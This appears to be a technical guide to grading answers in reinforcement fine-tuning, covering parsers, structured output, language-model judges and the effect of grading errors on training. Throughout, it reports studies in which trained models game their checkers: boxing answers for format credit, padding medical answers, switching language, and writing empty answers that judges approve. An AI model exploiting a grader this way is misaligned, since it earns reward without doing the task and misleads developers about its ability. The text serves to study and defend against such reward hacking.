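Xin's cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. That's reasonable for rounded decimals but not for counts. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 people from 20, and the cascade would accept any whole number within 12 of that. Xin tested answers that were wrong by 1. The cascade accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. Overall it accepted 16% of these wrong answers, and the other three configurations accepted none. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference answer is a whole number would fix this.

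Normalisation can also delete information needed to tell answers apart. VLMEvalKit's code drops the subscript that gives a number's base. If both answers pass through that step, 101 in base 2 and 101 in base 3 become identical, although they equal 5 and 10. The old leaderboard checker parsed the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as only 0. If it parsed its reference answers the same way, it would have accepted the equation of any other plane written in that form.

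Fallback rules for extraction carry a similar risk. For multiple-choice tests, *Tulu 3* describes looking first for the requested sentence, then for looser wording, then for the last letter in brackets, and finally for the last standalone capital letter. One of those tests, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options, labeled A to J, so a response that ended "I am not sure" could count as choosing option I. This would be rare in an evaluation, but in training it could reward a model for not answering.

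### How format rules shape the model

A checker that accepts only boxed answers also rewards the model for using the box, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems but boxes its answer only half the time, regardless of whether it is right. Its average reward is 0.3, and boxing every answer would raise that to 0.6 without making the model any better at mathematics.

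Some developers add a separate format reward, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. Even a small one can have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers in a group are wrong and one earns a 0.1 bonus for its box, that answer's advantage is +1.73, the same as for a lone correct answer in a pass/fail group. The bonus has no effect once every answer in a group has a box, so there is little reason to add it if the model already follows the format nearly every time.

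When answers are checked by parsing, a model that has learned the expected format can appear to have learned the subject. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) made four comparisons between a 7-billion-parameter base model and a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Two of the comparisons used the same base model. On multiple-choice questions in other subjects, extraction code from public projects showed an average gain of 22.5 points. When Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that also recognises answers stated in ordinary text, the gain was only 4.0 points. The trained models had mostly moved their answers into a box, which appeared in 58.3% of their readable responses, against 26.6% for the base models.

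Overall, 82% of the apparent gain came from format. When language models read the responses instead of Lyu's program, the share was 77%. The 82% figure doesn't necessarily apply to published gains, because Lyu wrote the prompts and used some of the extraction code on tests that its developers don't use it for. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with another recipe showed almost no format gain. The 7-billion-parameter models also showed almost none on ordinary mathematics problems when the extractor read only boxed answers, because the base models already boxed nearly every answer to those problems.

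Mathematics scores can still mislead when the starting model is less consistent about boxing its answers. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) reports a 34.8-point gain on MATH, during which the share of boxed answers rose from 55.2% to 91.6%. Accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. On those figures, the extra boxes account for about 31 of the 34.8 points. However, some of the unboxed answers may have been unfinished or wrong, and the researchers did not regrade them. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a gain of about 2.5 points under strict scoring, and half that when the checker also reads unboxed answers.

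Models also adapt to a checker's unintended quirks. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model learned to reply in Chinese.

Length limits act as another format rule. A response that reaches the limit usually stops before the final box and earns 0, even if its reasoning was correct up to that point. Gupta and Joshi note that the DAPO researchers regarded such penalties as noise in the reward. Trainers can instead leave unfinished responses out of the update, which helped in another study at short limits but not at long ones. The penalty is fair, though, if the finished product will have the same limit. The last-number rule is a poor choice for unfinished responses because it can reward an intermediate result that happens to match the correct answer.

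### Structured output

Outside mathematics, a developer can avoid most extraction problems by using structured output. The developer supplies a schema, and the model responds in JSON, a text format made of named fields. For an invoice, the fields might be the total, the currency and the due date. The grader reads each field by name instead of searching through prose. In OpenAI's system, graders can read these fields only if the developer has set a response format for the task.

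The values still need normalising. OpenAI warns that an exact text comparison of the arguments in a tool call (a request from the model to run a program) can fail because the model wrote 1 instead of 1.0, or abbreviated the name of a state. It suggests using a similarity score or a model judge instead. For numbers and dates, it is safer to parse the values and compare them exactly, because a similarity score would also give credit to an invoice total with one wrong digit.

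A careful schema prevents many of these mismatches. A field called "rate_percent" shows that the answer should be 5, not 0.05. A numeric field rules out "about 5", and a fixed date format distinguishes 3 April from 4 March. For a label, the schema can list the permitted values. The schema can also fix the decimal separator, which matters because 1.234 on a German invoice means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four. But an answer that fits the schema can still contain a wrong total, so it still needs to be compared with the reference answer.

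### Where parsing is enough

Parsing works well when the developer can specify the form of the answer. This is possible for numbers with a stated unit and precision, labels from a fixed list, medical codes, dates and most extracted fields. For mathematics, dataset builders often make parsing work by leaving out unsuitable questions. *Big-Math* (2025) describes keeping only problems with a single correct answer that is a value or a formula, and removing proofs and questions whose answers are easy to guess.

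Even then, the checker needs testing before a long run. A simple first test is to compare every reference answer with itself, which exposes parsing failures. In Xin's more thorough method, which needs only an ordinary processor, the developer writes a few harmless variants of each answer, which should all pass, and a few near misses, such as 5 for 0.05 or 10,001 for 10,000, which should all fail. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* describes another useful check, running three scorers on the same answers so that disagreements show where one of them is failing.

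Choosing only questions that suit the checker limits what the model practises. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers are harder to check. Rule-based checkers also recognise far fewer correct answers outside mathematics. A comparison cited by Gupta and Joshi found that they accepted 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science.

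The simplest rules cover even fewer answers. *AutoVerifier* (2026) tested rules for matching exact text, option letters and exact numbers on 8,295 items from four collections built to test answer checkers. The rules produced a verdict on only 6% of the items, and 96.4% of those verdicts were correct. These collections probably contain more awkward cases than an ordinary training set, and the rules included no algebra. But algebra wouldn't help match "odd" with "any odd number of participants". Developers who keep adding rules for such pairs will eventually need a checker that can interpret sentences. One common compromise is to apply the rules first and send only the rejected answers to a language model.

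## Checking answers with a language model

A language model can compare answers that a parser can't. For example, it will usually recognise that the answer "odd" matches the reference "any odd number of participants", without anyone writing a rule for it. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, or a verifier when it only decides whether an answer is correct. A developer can work out what a parser will accept by reading its rules, but can only find out what a judge will accept by testing it. During training, the model will submit far more answers to the judge than any developer will test.

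### Four jobs for a judge

A grader can use a judge in four different ways:

| Job | What the judge reads | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the answer | The response | The final answer, which a program then compares | Find the deadline in a long letter |
| Judge equivalence | The answer and the reference answer | Same or different | 45° and π/4 |
| Score quality against a reference | The answer and an expert's answer | A score | Mark an explanation of a security policy |
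| Score quality without a reference | The prompt and the answer | A score | Rate how clear a summary is |

Extraction requires the least trust in the judge, because a program still makes the comparison. It goes wrong mainly when the judge corrects the answer instead of copying it. If a response ends with 24 but the judge solves the problem itself and reports the correct answer, 42, the wrong response receives a reward. A developer can catch this by checking that the extracted text appears word for word in the response.

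A language model judging equivalence only has to recognise two forms of the same answer, not solve the problem. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a geometry question whose reference answer is the number of ways to choose four things from n. A rule-based checker rejected a model's answer of n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24, which is the same quantity. Sometimes the judge also needs to see the question, because 45° matches π/4 only if π/4 is an angle in radians.

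Scoring against a reference is harder, because the judge has to determine how much each difference matters. Without a reference, the judge also has to supply the standard for a good answer. *Soft-SVeRL* is about tasks where exact reference answers are unavailable or insufficient and the reward has to come from the prompt and response alone.

Judging without a reference is especially risky when the question does have a right answer. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which such a judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Zhou and colleagues measured this outside training, but RFT is meant to make the model stronger, so a judge that is adequate at first may miss more wrong answers as training continues.

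A judge can sometimes gather its own evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate software through its screens, describes a system called ProRe. Its judge sends a second model into the live software to check what happened, instead of reading a log of what the first model did.

### Prompted or trained, with or without reasoning

A prompted judge is a general model that follows written instructions, so a developer can change what it accepts by editing those instructions. A trained checker is a model, usually a small one, fine-tuned on examples of right and wrong answers.

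*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes how to train a checker with the same kind of reinforcement learning that RFT uses. Each training example contains a question, a model's answer, and a label of 1 if the answer matches the reference or 0 if it doesn't. The checker is rewarded when its verdict agrees with the label, so it also learns any mistakes in the labels. For example, if a parser produced the labels and wrongly rejected the answer "odd", the checker is rewarded for rejecting it too.

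Judges also differ in whether they write out reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning helps when a judge must do a calculation to see that two answers are equal, such as converting degrees to radians, but it uses more tokens. xVerify, a family of trained checkers with as few as half a billion parameters, returns only the verdict. Researchers call such checkers discriminative and those that write out their reasoning generative.

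### Building and testing a judge

The prompt has to specify what the judge should compare, what it should ignore and what each score means. A sample prompt in OpenAI's grader documentation asks for 1 if the two answers match exactly, 0.5 if they are "somewhat similar in meaning" and 0 otherwise. The accompanying code tries it on the answer 0.9 with a reference of 1.0. Those two numbers might count as somewhat similar in a weather forecast but not in a drug dose, and the prompt doesn't tell the judge how to decide.

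An anchored scale fixes this by describing each level. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses an anchored scale from 0 to 10 for judges that look for cheating. It turns each score into a yes or no using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest answers. The threshold differs by judge and task because judges tend to use different parts of the scale. A developer who replaces the judge model should therefore set any threshold again.

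Under GRPO, a judge that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm, but small accidental differences between scores can. If four equally good answers score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last one gets an advantage of +1.73. Such accidents are less common on a scale with a few well-described levels than on one that allows three decimal places.

OpenAI also recommends putting examples of great, fair and poor answers in the judge's prompt. Its system requires the judge to reply in a fixed format that lists the score before the reasoning steps. If the judge writes the fields in that order, the score can't depend on the steps, unless the judge is a reasoning model that worked through them before replying.

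The next step is to compare the judge's scores with experts' grades. OpenAI advises collecting answers from models and trusted experts, having experts grade them, and checking whether the judge can tell the better answers from the worse ones. The judge's scores should rank the answers in the same order as the experts do. For GRPO, this is a more useful test than matching the experts' exact numbers, since training depends on how answers to the same prompt compare.

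A judge's overall agreement with experts can mislead when most of the test answers are good, because a judge that approves everything will look accurate. The developer needs to measure separately how often the judge rejects good answers and how often it approves bad ones. The bad answers should include some written to fool the judge.

### A worked case: medical answers in one phrase

In OpenAI's experiment with o4-mini on medical questions, each question described a patient, and the model had to reply with exactly one phrase, such as a diagnosis. The first judge rewarded padded answers. OpenAI's guide includes the full prompts.

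OpenAI's earlier text-matching grader put 85% of the weight on shared wording. It scored "gallstone ileus" at 0.82 when the reference was "gall stone ileus", although they differ only by a space. It also scored "hypopituitarism" at 0.48 when the reference was "pituitary adenoma", a different diagnosis.

The first judge was GPT-4.1, a general OpenAI model. Its prompt told it to add up points:

- 0.15 for identical wording
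- 0.35 for a clinical synonym
- 0.35 for the same family of diseases
- 0.15 for a partly shared term
- −0.10 for an unrelated answer

Under this scheme, a wrong disease from the right family earns 0.5 if it shares a word with the reference. A perfect answer earns the full 1 only if the judge also counts it as a synonym of itself, a member of its own disease family and a partial match. Unsurprisingly, the model learned to pad its answers, since the judge's prompt neither penalised extra material nor included the instruction to answer in one phrase.

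The second prompt replaced the points with six levels, from 1.00 for the same concept down to 0 for an unrelated one. The level counted for 90% of the score and spelling similarity for 10%. An answer could also lose 0.05 for leaving out a critical word such as "acute". OpenAI added seven worked examples and tested the new prompt on the padded answers that the old one had scored too high.

This prompt is much better, but its examples contain mistakes. One gives "pancreatitis" a score of 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis". Under the prompt's rules, the answer should have lost 0.05 for the missing "acute". The example also puts the spelling similarity at 0.78, but deleting six of the 18 characters leaves a similarity of 0.67. Correcting both mistakes gives a score of about 0.78. Language models are poor at counting letters, and a developer could avoid such errors by having the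 judge choose the level and leaving the arithmetic to a Python grader.

In another example, the judge gives 0.825 to "riboflavin deficiency", a medical condition, when the reference is "riboflavin", a vitamin. Whether the difference is harmless depends on the question, but the judge received only the two answers.

OpenAI used o3, another of its own models, instead of doctors to check whether better answers scored higher. It revised the prompt until the two models' judgments matched. According to the guide, real projects need expert reviewers for this check.

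Over three runs on the 100 test questions, the average score rose from 0.667 before training to 0.719 after. Three runs of the untuned o3 on the same questions scored 0.649, 0.672 and 0.714, so single runs of one model can differ by more than this gain. The tuned model also used about 1,820 reasoning tokens per question, up from 424, which would make it considerably more expensive to run.

### Asking a model only about rejected answers

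Parsers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. A combined checker therefore runs the parser first, rewards every answer the parser accepts, and sends only the rejected answers to a language model judge.

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets. Language models wrote two answers to each problem, 8,000 in total, and GPT-4o labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Two people labelled a separate sample of 1,000 answers, some of them in general science, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

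Huang and colleagues then ran three rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was about 99% or higher in almost every case. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepted, averaged 86% for the checker in verl and 92–93% for Math-Verify and the Qwen2.5-Math checker. They lead with the 86% figure, although it is the lowest of the three. If 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, a recall of 86% means that 84 correct answers receive no reward.

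Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, whose answers are more complicated and so harder to parse.

The table gives averages over the four training sets for Math-Verify, for a small DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and for the two combined:

| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
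| Math-Verify alone | 99.5% | 92.9% |
| Small model alone | 97.5% | 76.1% |
| Math-Verify, then the small model | 98.0% | 95.7% |

By itself, the small model missed more correct answers than the Math-Verify parser did, partly because it reasoned too long about easy comparisons. It was useful as a second check on answers the parser had rejected, though far from reliable. It found about half of the correct answers in that group, and about a third of the answers it approved were wrong. The combined precision stays high only because most approvals come from the parser.

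Huang and colleagues then used these checkers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and to 57.3 with the combined checker. Training with the combined checker took 25.7% longer, but training longer with Math-Verify alone did not match that score. These are the scores of the best checkpoint in each run, so some of the difference could be luck.

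The gain was larger in general science, where Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers. A combined checker built on a trained model called general-verifier raised the final score on GPQA-Diamond, a hard subset of the GPQA science questions, from 41.4% to 45.0%. The subset has only 198 questions, so the difference is about seven questions.

TinyV, the checker that Xu and colleagues built after their audit of rejected answers, works the same way. It sends only the parser's rejections to a small trained model. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 10% on a test they built from questions whose answers are hard to check. But they don't report how often TinyV approves wrong answers, which is the main risk of adding a judge.

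The combined design also saves money. With 300 prompts, 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the data, a run produces 24,000 answers. If the parser accepts 60% of them, the judge checks only the remaining 9,600. OpenAI charges for the judge's tokens on top of the training. It suggests testing the judge on the untrained model's answers first, then starting with a small run.

### A more accurate checker that gave worse results

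Huang and colleagues gave the small DeepSeek model further training because it had missed half of the correct answers. They had it write several judgments of each of a few thousand answers, kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of these judgments. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

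When the improved checker was used in the same training setup, the reward shot up after about 450 steps. GPT-4o graded sampled answers to 1,000 training problems at every checkpoint to test whether the answers had really improved. Its grades did not rise with the reward, and they fell steeply towards the end of the run. Instead of solving the problems, the model had learned to write answers with no content, which some judges approve.

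The best checkpoint before the collapse scored 55.6, barely above the 55.0 reached with the parser alone. On a second mathematics dataset, the model trained with this checker reached 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the parser. In general science, it finished at 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training. The parser gave better results on two of the three datasets even though it rejects many correct answers.

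Huang and colleagues then tested 16 judges with deliberately bad answers. Nearly all approved a noticeable share of at least one kind. The exceptions were the two xVerify models, which return only a verdict and approved almost none. When they trained a model with the larger xVerify as the second step of a combined checker, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The model's AIME 2024 score was still at its highest, 21.7%, near the end of the run, compared with 15.3% for the best checkpoint trained with Math-Verify alone.

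Based on this evidence, Huang and colleagues recommend checkers that give only a verdict. They argue that a bad answer can't mislead a checker's reasoning if the checker writes none, and that training on verdicts teaches the checker to ignore style. Both explanations are plausible, but other researchers built xVerify using different training data, so this comparison can't establish that leaving out the reasoning protects it.

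A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also a weak guide to how useful it will be. xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison by xVerify's developers in which using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

Two benchmarks published in 2026, both called VerifyBench, compare judges on fixed sets of answers. Yan and colleagues found that general models lose about 20 points of accuracy on the harder items in their version, while the best systems lose about 8. They also found that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made models worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved them. Using the other VerifyBench, Li and colleagues found that trained checkers are more accurate than general models but miss some valid forms of an answer.

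A benchmark can therefore rule out a bad judge, but Huang and colleagues' experience suggests that a good score doesn't make a judge safe to train against. The CompassVerifier paper, which introduces another trained checker, reports that when checkers disagreed about an answer, the answer was usually wrong, which suggests that judges tend to accept too many wrong answers.

### Why training finds some weaknesses and not others

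Before its extra training, the small DeepSeek model also approved many bad answers in tests, but no model learned to exploit this in Huang and colleagues' training runs. They suggested that the model in training was too weak to find the flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) give a more precise explanation. Training can reinforce a bad answer only if the model writes it and the judge approves it, so they multiply the rate at which the model writes such answers by the rate at which the judge approves them, and call the result exposure.

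Suppose a training step produces 256 answers. If 2% of them are bad in one way and the judge approves 60% of those, that kind of bad answer is rewarded about three times per step. If another kind makes up 0.3% of the answers and the judge approves 90% of those, it is rewarded only about 0.7 times per step. The first kind should come to dominate the model's answers sooner, even though the judge catches it more often.

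To test this, Lyu and colleagues ran 36 training runs with a small Qwen model and seven judges. On its own, the model wrote the bad answers they were watching for only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so for 33 of the runs they first fine-tuned it on data that included such answers. The model then exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the first weakness it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That weakness also had the highest approval rate in only six of them.

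A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted worse than chance whether the model being fine-tuned would exploit it. Huang and colleagues' trained checker was more accurate than the model it came from (97.9% against 93.3%). On hard problems, the model being fine-tuned exploited the trained checker in all three runs and the original in only one. It never exploited a third checker, xVerify.

Bad answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, so the rate of 12 out of 33 can't be used to estimate how often a normal run would go wrong. The prediction also held in six further runs, where bad answers made up only 3% to 3.8% of the data.

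Every case of exploitation came from hard problems, and the GRPO formula explains why. On a hard problem, a bad answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only rewarded answer out of eight, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. On an easy problem where six of the other answers are correct, the same bad answer gets only +0.38. Selecting hard prompts to keep training informative therefore also increases the effect of the judge's mistakes.

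### Larger judges and more judges

Larger judges usually approve fewer bad answers, but not always. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B approved 1.2% of the bad answers on average, while a version of the same size specialised for mathematics approved 12.0%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 approved 16.6% of one kind of bad answer that the 14-billion and 72-billion versions always rejected.

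Other tests produced much higher rates. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-72B approved similar bad answers 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. The same Qwen model approved only 1.2% in Huang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different bad answers, and Huang and colleagues prompted untrained judges to reject nonsense, which probably accounts for some of the gap. A published error rate for a judge model is of little use to a developer with a different prompt.

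A larger judge can still be worth the extra compute because it makes fewer ordinary mistakes. Plesner and colleagues found that a model's reward levelled off at 0.704 when it was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge.

Another option is to ask several judges and take a majority vote, but this helps less than it could because judges tend to fail on the same answers. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Kohli, in another study from the survey, estimates that nine leading models together carry only about as much information as two independent votes. More sophisticated ways of combining their verdicts recovered at most 11% of what the panel loses to shared mistakes. A method from Zhao, Shin and colleagues beat simple voting on most benchmarks,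 but neither group has tried its method in training. Nine judges also cost nine times as much to run as one of the same size.

### Defences tested in training

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitation during training, each on one task or a few models. Huang and colleagues' run with xVerify is one of them.

Li, Wu and Liu tried retraining the judge on the answers that fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong answers the judge approved per run fell from 655 to 42. Across two datasets, retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. But when they searched again, they found new bad answers that the retrained judges approved between 9% and 31% of the time. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one known weakness in four runs, the model went on to exploit another.

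A judge can also do less damage if the grader seldom relies on it. Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Models learned to exploit it when it supplied the whole reward, but not when the grader used it only for groups in which every answer had failed the ordinary check. This resembles a combined checker, except that the second model never overrides the parser in a group where an answer has already passed.

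Some defences occasionally use a more trustworthy but expensive grader. Egashira and colleagues tested this on arithmetic tasks with a deliberately faulty checker. When the fault would otherwise have stalled training, using a perfect grader on every tenth step was enough to keep the model learning, though more slowly. When the fault would have caused a collapse, they needed the perfect grader on every second step, and the model still kept writing the kind of answer that the faulty checker rewarded.

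There is less evidence for the other two ways researchers often suggest to harden a judge. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on cut-off responses labelled as wrong, which reduced its approval of answers with no content to 0.1%, but they measured this only on fixed answers. The survey of screen-operating agents describes WebRL, which keeps updating its reward model on the current model's own attempts so that the judge is trained on new tricks as they appear, but it lists keeping judges reliable through long training as an unsolved problem.

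Until a defence has been shown to work more widely, developers need a way to notice exploitation early. OpenAI advises comparing the judge's scores with expert grades, because a model that has learned to exploit the judge will get high scores from the judge and low grades from the experts. Huang and colleagues' periodic check with GPT-4o is cheaper and can be run at every checkpoint. It works only if the second judge doesn't share the first one's weaknesses, so it is worth having a person read a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers as well.

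## What grading errors do to training

Every grader makes mistakes. A parser might reject the correct answer "odd", or a judge might approve an empty answer. The harm depends more on the kind of mistake than on the number. One model learned well with 40% of its questions graded backwards, while another collapsed because of a fault that at first affected very few answers.

### How much signal a faulty grader leaves

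Let a be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader rewards, and let b be the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it refuses. With rewards of 0 and 1, a wrong answer earns a on average and a correct one earns 1 − b. The model can learn only from the difference between them:

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that tosses a coin has a = b = 0.5, so its J is 0. If J is negative, wrong answers get a higher average reward than correct ones.

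At a pass rate of p, the average reward is a + Jp. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In expectation and for large groups, this puts a correct answer J(1 − p) above the average and a wrong answer Jp below it. With a perfect grader, these distances would be 1 − p and p. Grading errors therefore shrink the signal to J times its size, but don't change its direction as long as J is positive.

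This derivation assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, so every correct answer must have the same chance of rejection, whatever the question or wording. Real graders often break this assumption. For example, a parser that can't read inequalities will reject every correct answer written as one. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin in which rejections clustered within groups of eight answers, with a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain some of that. They also cite a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest, so a single J for that judge would not describe either quarter.

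### Calculating J for two graders

Cai and colleagues counted the errors two graders made on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. The rule-based checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model judge rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, including a response that miscopied the question and then printed a long row of empty boxes.

The paper expresses these counts as 10.4%, 16.2% and 33.6% of all 500 answers. The false negative rate b has to be a share of the correct answers, and the false positive rate a has to be a share of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi repeat the paper's percentages as if they were these rates, which would give the judge a J of about 0.50 and make it seem usable.

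The appendix with the counts doesn't give that split, but the same model scored 52.0% on MATH-500 before training, which suggests about 260 correct answers and 240 wrong ones. The rates then come out very differently:

| Grader | a | b | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0 of 240, or 0% | 52 of 260, or 20% | 0.80 |
| Model judge | 168 of 240, or 70% | 81 of 260, or 31% | −0.01 |

The 260 is an estimate, but no split of the 500 answers gives this judge a J above about 0.04, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which answers were right. Cai and colleagues also trained the same model on rewards from a model judge alone. The trained model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 25.2 to 29.6, while training with the rule-based checker brought it to 41.1.

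### Two graders with the same J

J leaves out something a developer would want to know, namely how many of the rewarded answers are correct. Gupta and Joshi report properly separated rates for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. It accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, so its J is 0.588. (The researchers made the wrong answers by corrupting text, and real mistakes may be harder to spot.) Now imagine a lenient grader with the two rates swapped. Its J is also 0.588, but at a pass rate of 20% the two behave quite differently:

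| | Perfect grader | Strict grader | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate a | 0% | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| False negative rate b | 0% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Share of all answers rewarded | 20% | 14% | 51% |
| Share of rewarded answers that are correct | 100% | 88% | 38% |
| Average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one | 2.50 | 1.71 | 1.18 |

The last row is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, because GRPO also divides by it. The lenient grader rewards about half of all answers, which makes the standard deviation large and the advantages small. At a pass rate of 80%, the strict grader gives the weaker signal instead. Leniency therefore weakens the signal most on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 1%, even the strict grader's false positive rate of 2.0% is too high, because only about 23% of the answers it rewards are correct.

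### Does the sign of J decide the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this reasoning into a theory of a whole training run. They treat the model as choosing between correct and wrong kinds of answer, and derive how quickly the pass rate changes:

rate of change of p = η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the pass rate rises or falls. In this theory, if J is positive, the pass rate climbs towards 100%, and grading errors affect only how fast it climbs. If J is zero, the pass rate doesn't change, and if J is negative, it falls to zero.

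The theory also predicts that false negatives slow the end of training. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, so ten times as many steps leave a hundredth of the mistakes, rather than the tenth left when there are any false negatives. When nearly every answer is correct, a perfect grader gives 0 only to the rare wrong answer. False negatives make that answer harder to distinguish because some correct answers also get 0.

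To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to write Python programs and corrupted the test results at chosen rates. As predicted, accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But the noisy runs did not reach the same final score within two passes through the data. Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 with clean rewards and, at a J of 0.3, scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The lenient grader's weaker advantages on hard prompts would explain why the score was lower with mostly false positives.

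Longer training might have closed the gap, but it would not do so in every setup. The basic equation leaves out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When that penalty is included, the theory predicts that the pass rate settles below 100%, at a level that depends on J. Many real runs use the penalty, so it is too optimistic to assume as a general rule that noise only slows learning.

### Random errors

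Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for some questions, so every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0. With 40% of questions reversed, J averages 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with PPO, still improved its MATH-500 score from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% reversed, it learned nothing, which fits a J of zero.

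The starting score in Lv and colleagues' run is very low, though. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 47.5% before any training. Part of the rise in Lv and colleagues' run probably came from the model learning to put its answer where the checker looks for it, which is easier than learning mathematics.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when grading was reversed on only 30% of questions. J was 0.4 in that run, twice its value in the successful Qwen run, so J can't explain the difference. Something about the starting model must matter too.

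It also matters whether the errors affect whole groups or single answers. In another study from the survey, Plesner and colleagues found that the best validation reward stayed within 2 points of a clean run when they flipped the rewards of up to 15% of groups, but fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points when they flipped 10% of individual rewards. One likely reason is that flipping a whole group has no effect on prompts that the model always fails. If all eight zeros in a group become ones, the rewards are still identical and the model doesn't change. If each zero has a 10% chance of becoming a one, 57% of such groups will contain at least one rewarded wrong answer, which training then reinforces.

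The loss varies widely between setups. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. They had left out GRPO's usual limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring the limit in a short follow-up recovered about 6 points.

Grading errors can also damage performance outside the trained task, which a developer who tests only that task would miss. Cai and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general benchmarks after mathematics training with artificial noise in the rewards. Their standard setting was a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, which gives a comfortable J of 0.7. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with this noise but stayed at 73.9% after training on clean rewards. GPQA accuracy fell from 28.4% to 19.4%. Since guessing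 among four options would score 25%, the model had probably lost some of its ability to answer in the expected form as well as some of its knowledge.

### Errors the model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to cause a random error, because nothing in the answer predicts it. A systematic error depends on something in the answer, such as a word or a format, which a model can learn to include or avoid. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Ai2's 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these perfectly, so the researchers could add one chosen fault to the grader and still track true accuracy at every step.

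| Fault added to the grader | What happened to true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flips rewards at random | Rose more slowly, usually to a similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | Rose more slowly, to a similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | Rose, then stalled early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Rose, then stalled at 64.3% |
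| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed to 0.6% |

The last two figures come from Gupta and Joshi, who give 85.6% for clean training.

The false negatives did little lasting harm because the model stopped using the marker that triggered them, and the grader was accurate after that. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English only caused a longer delay. A model that learns to avoid false negatives usually still gives correct answers, just in a different form, whereas one that learns to trigger false positives can earn reward without answering correctly.

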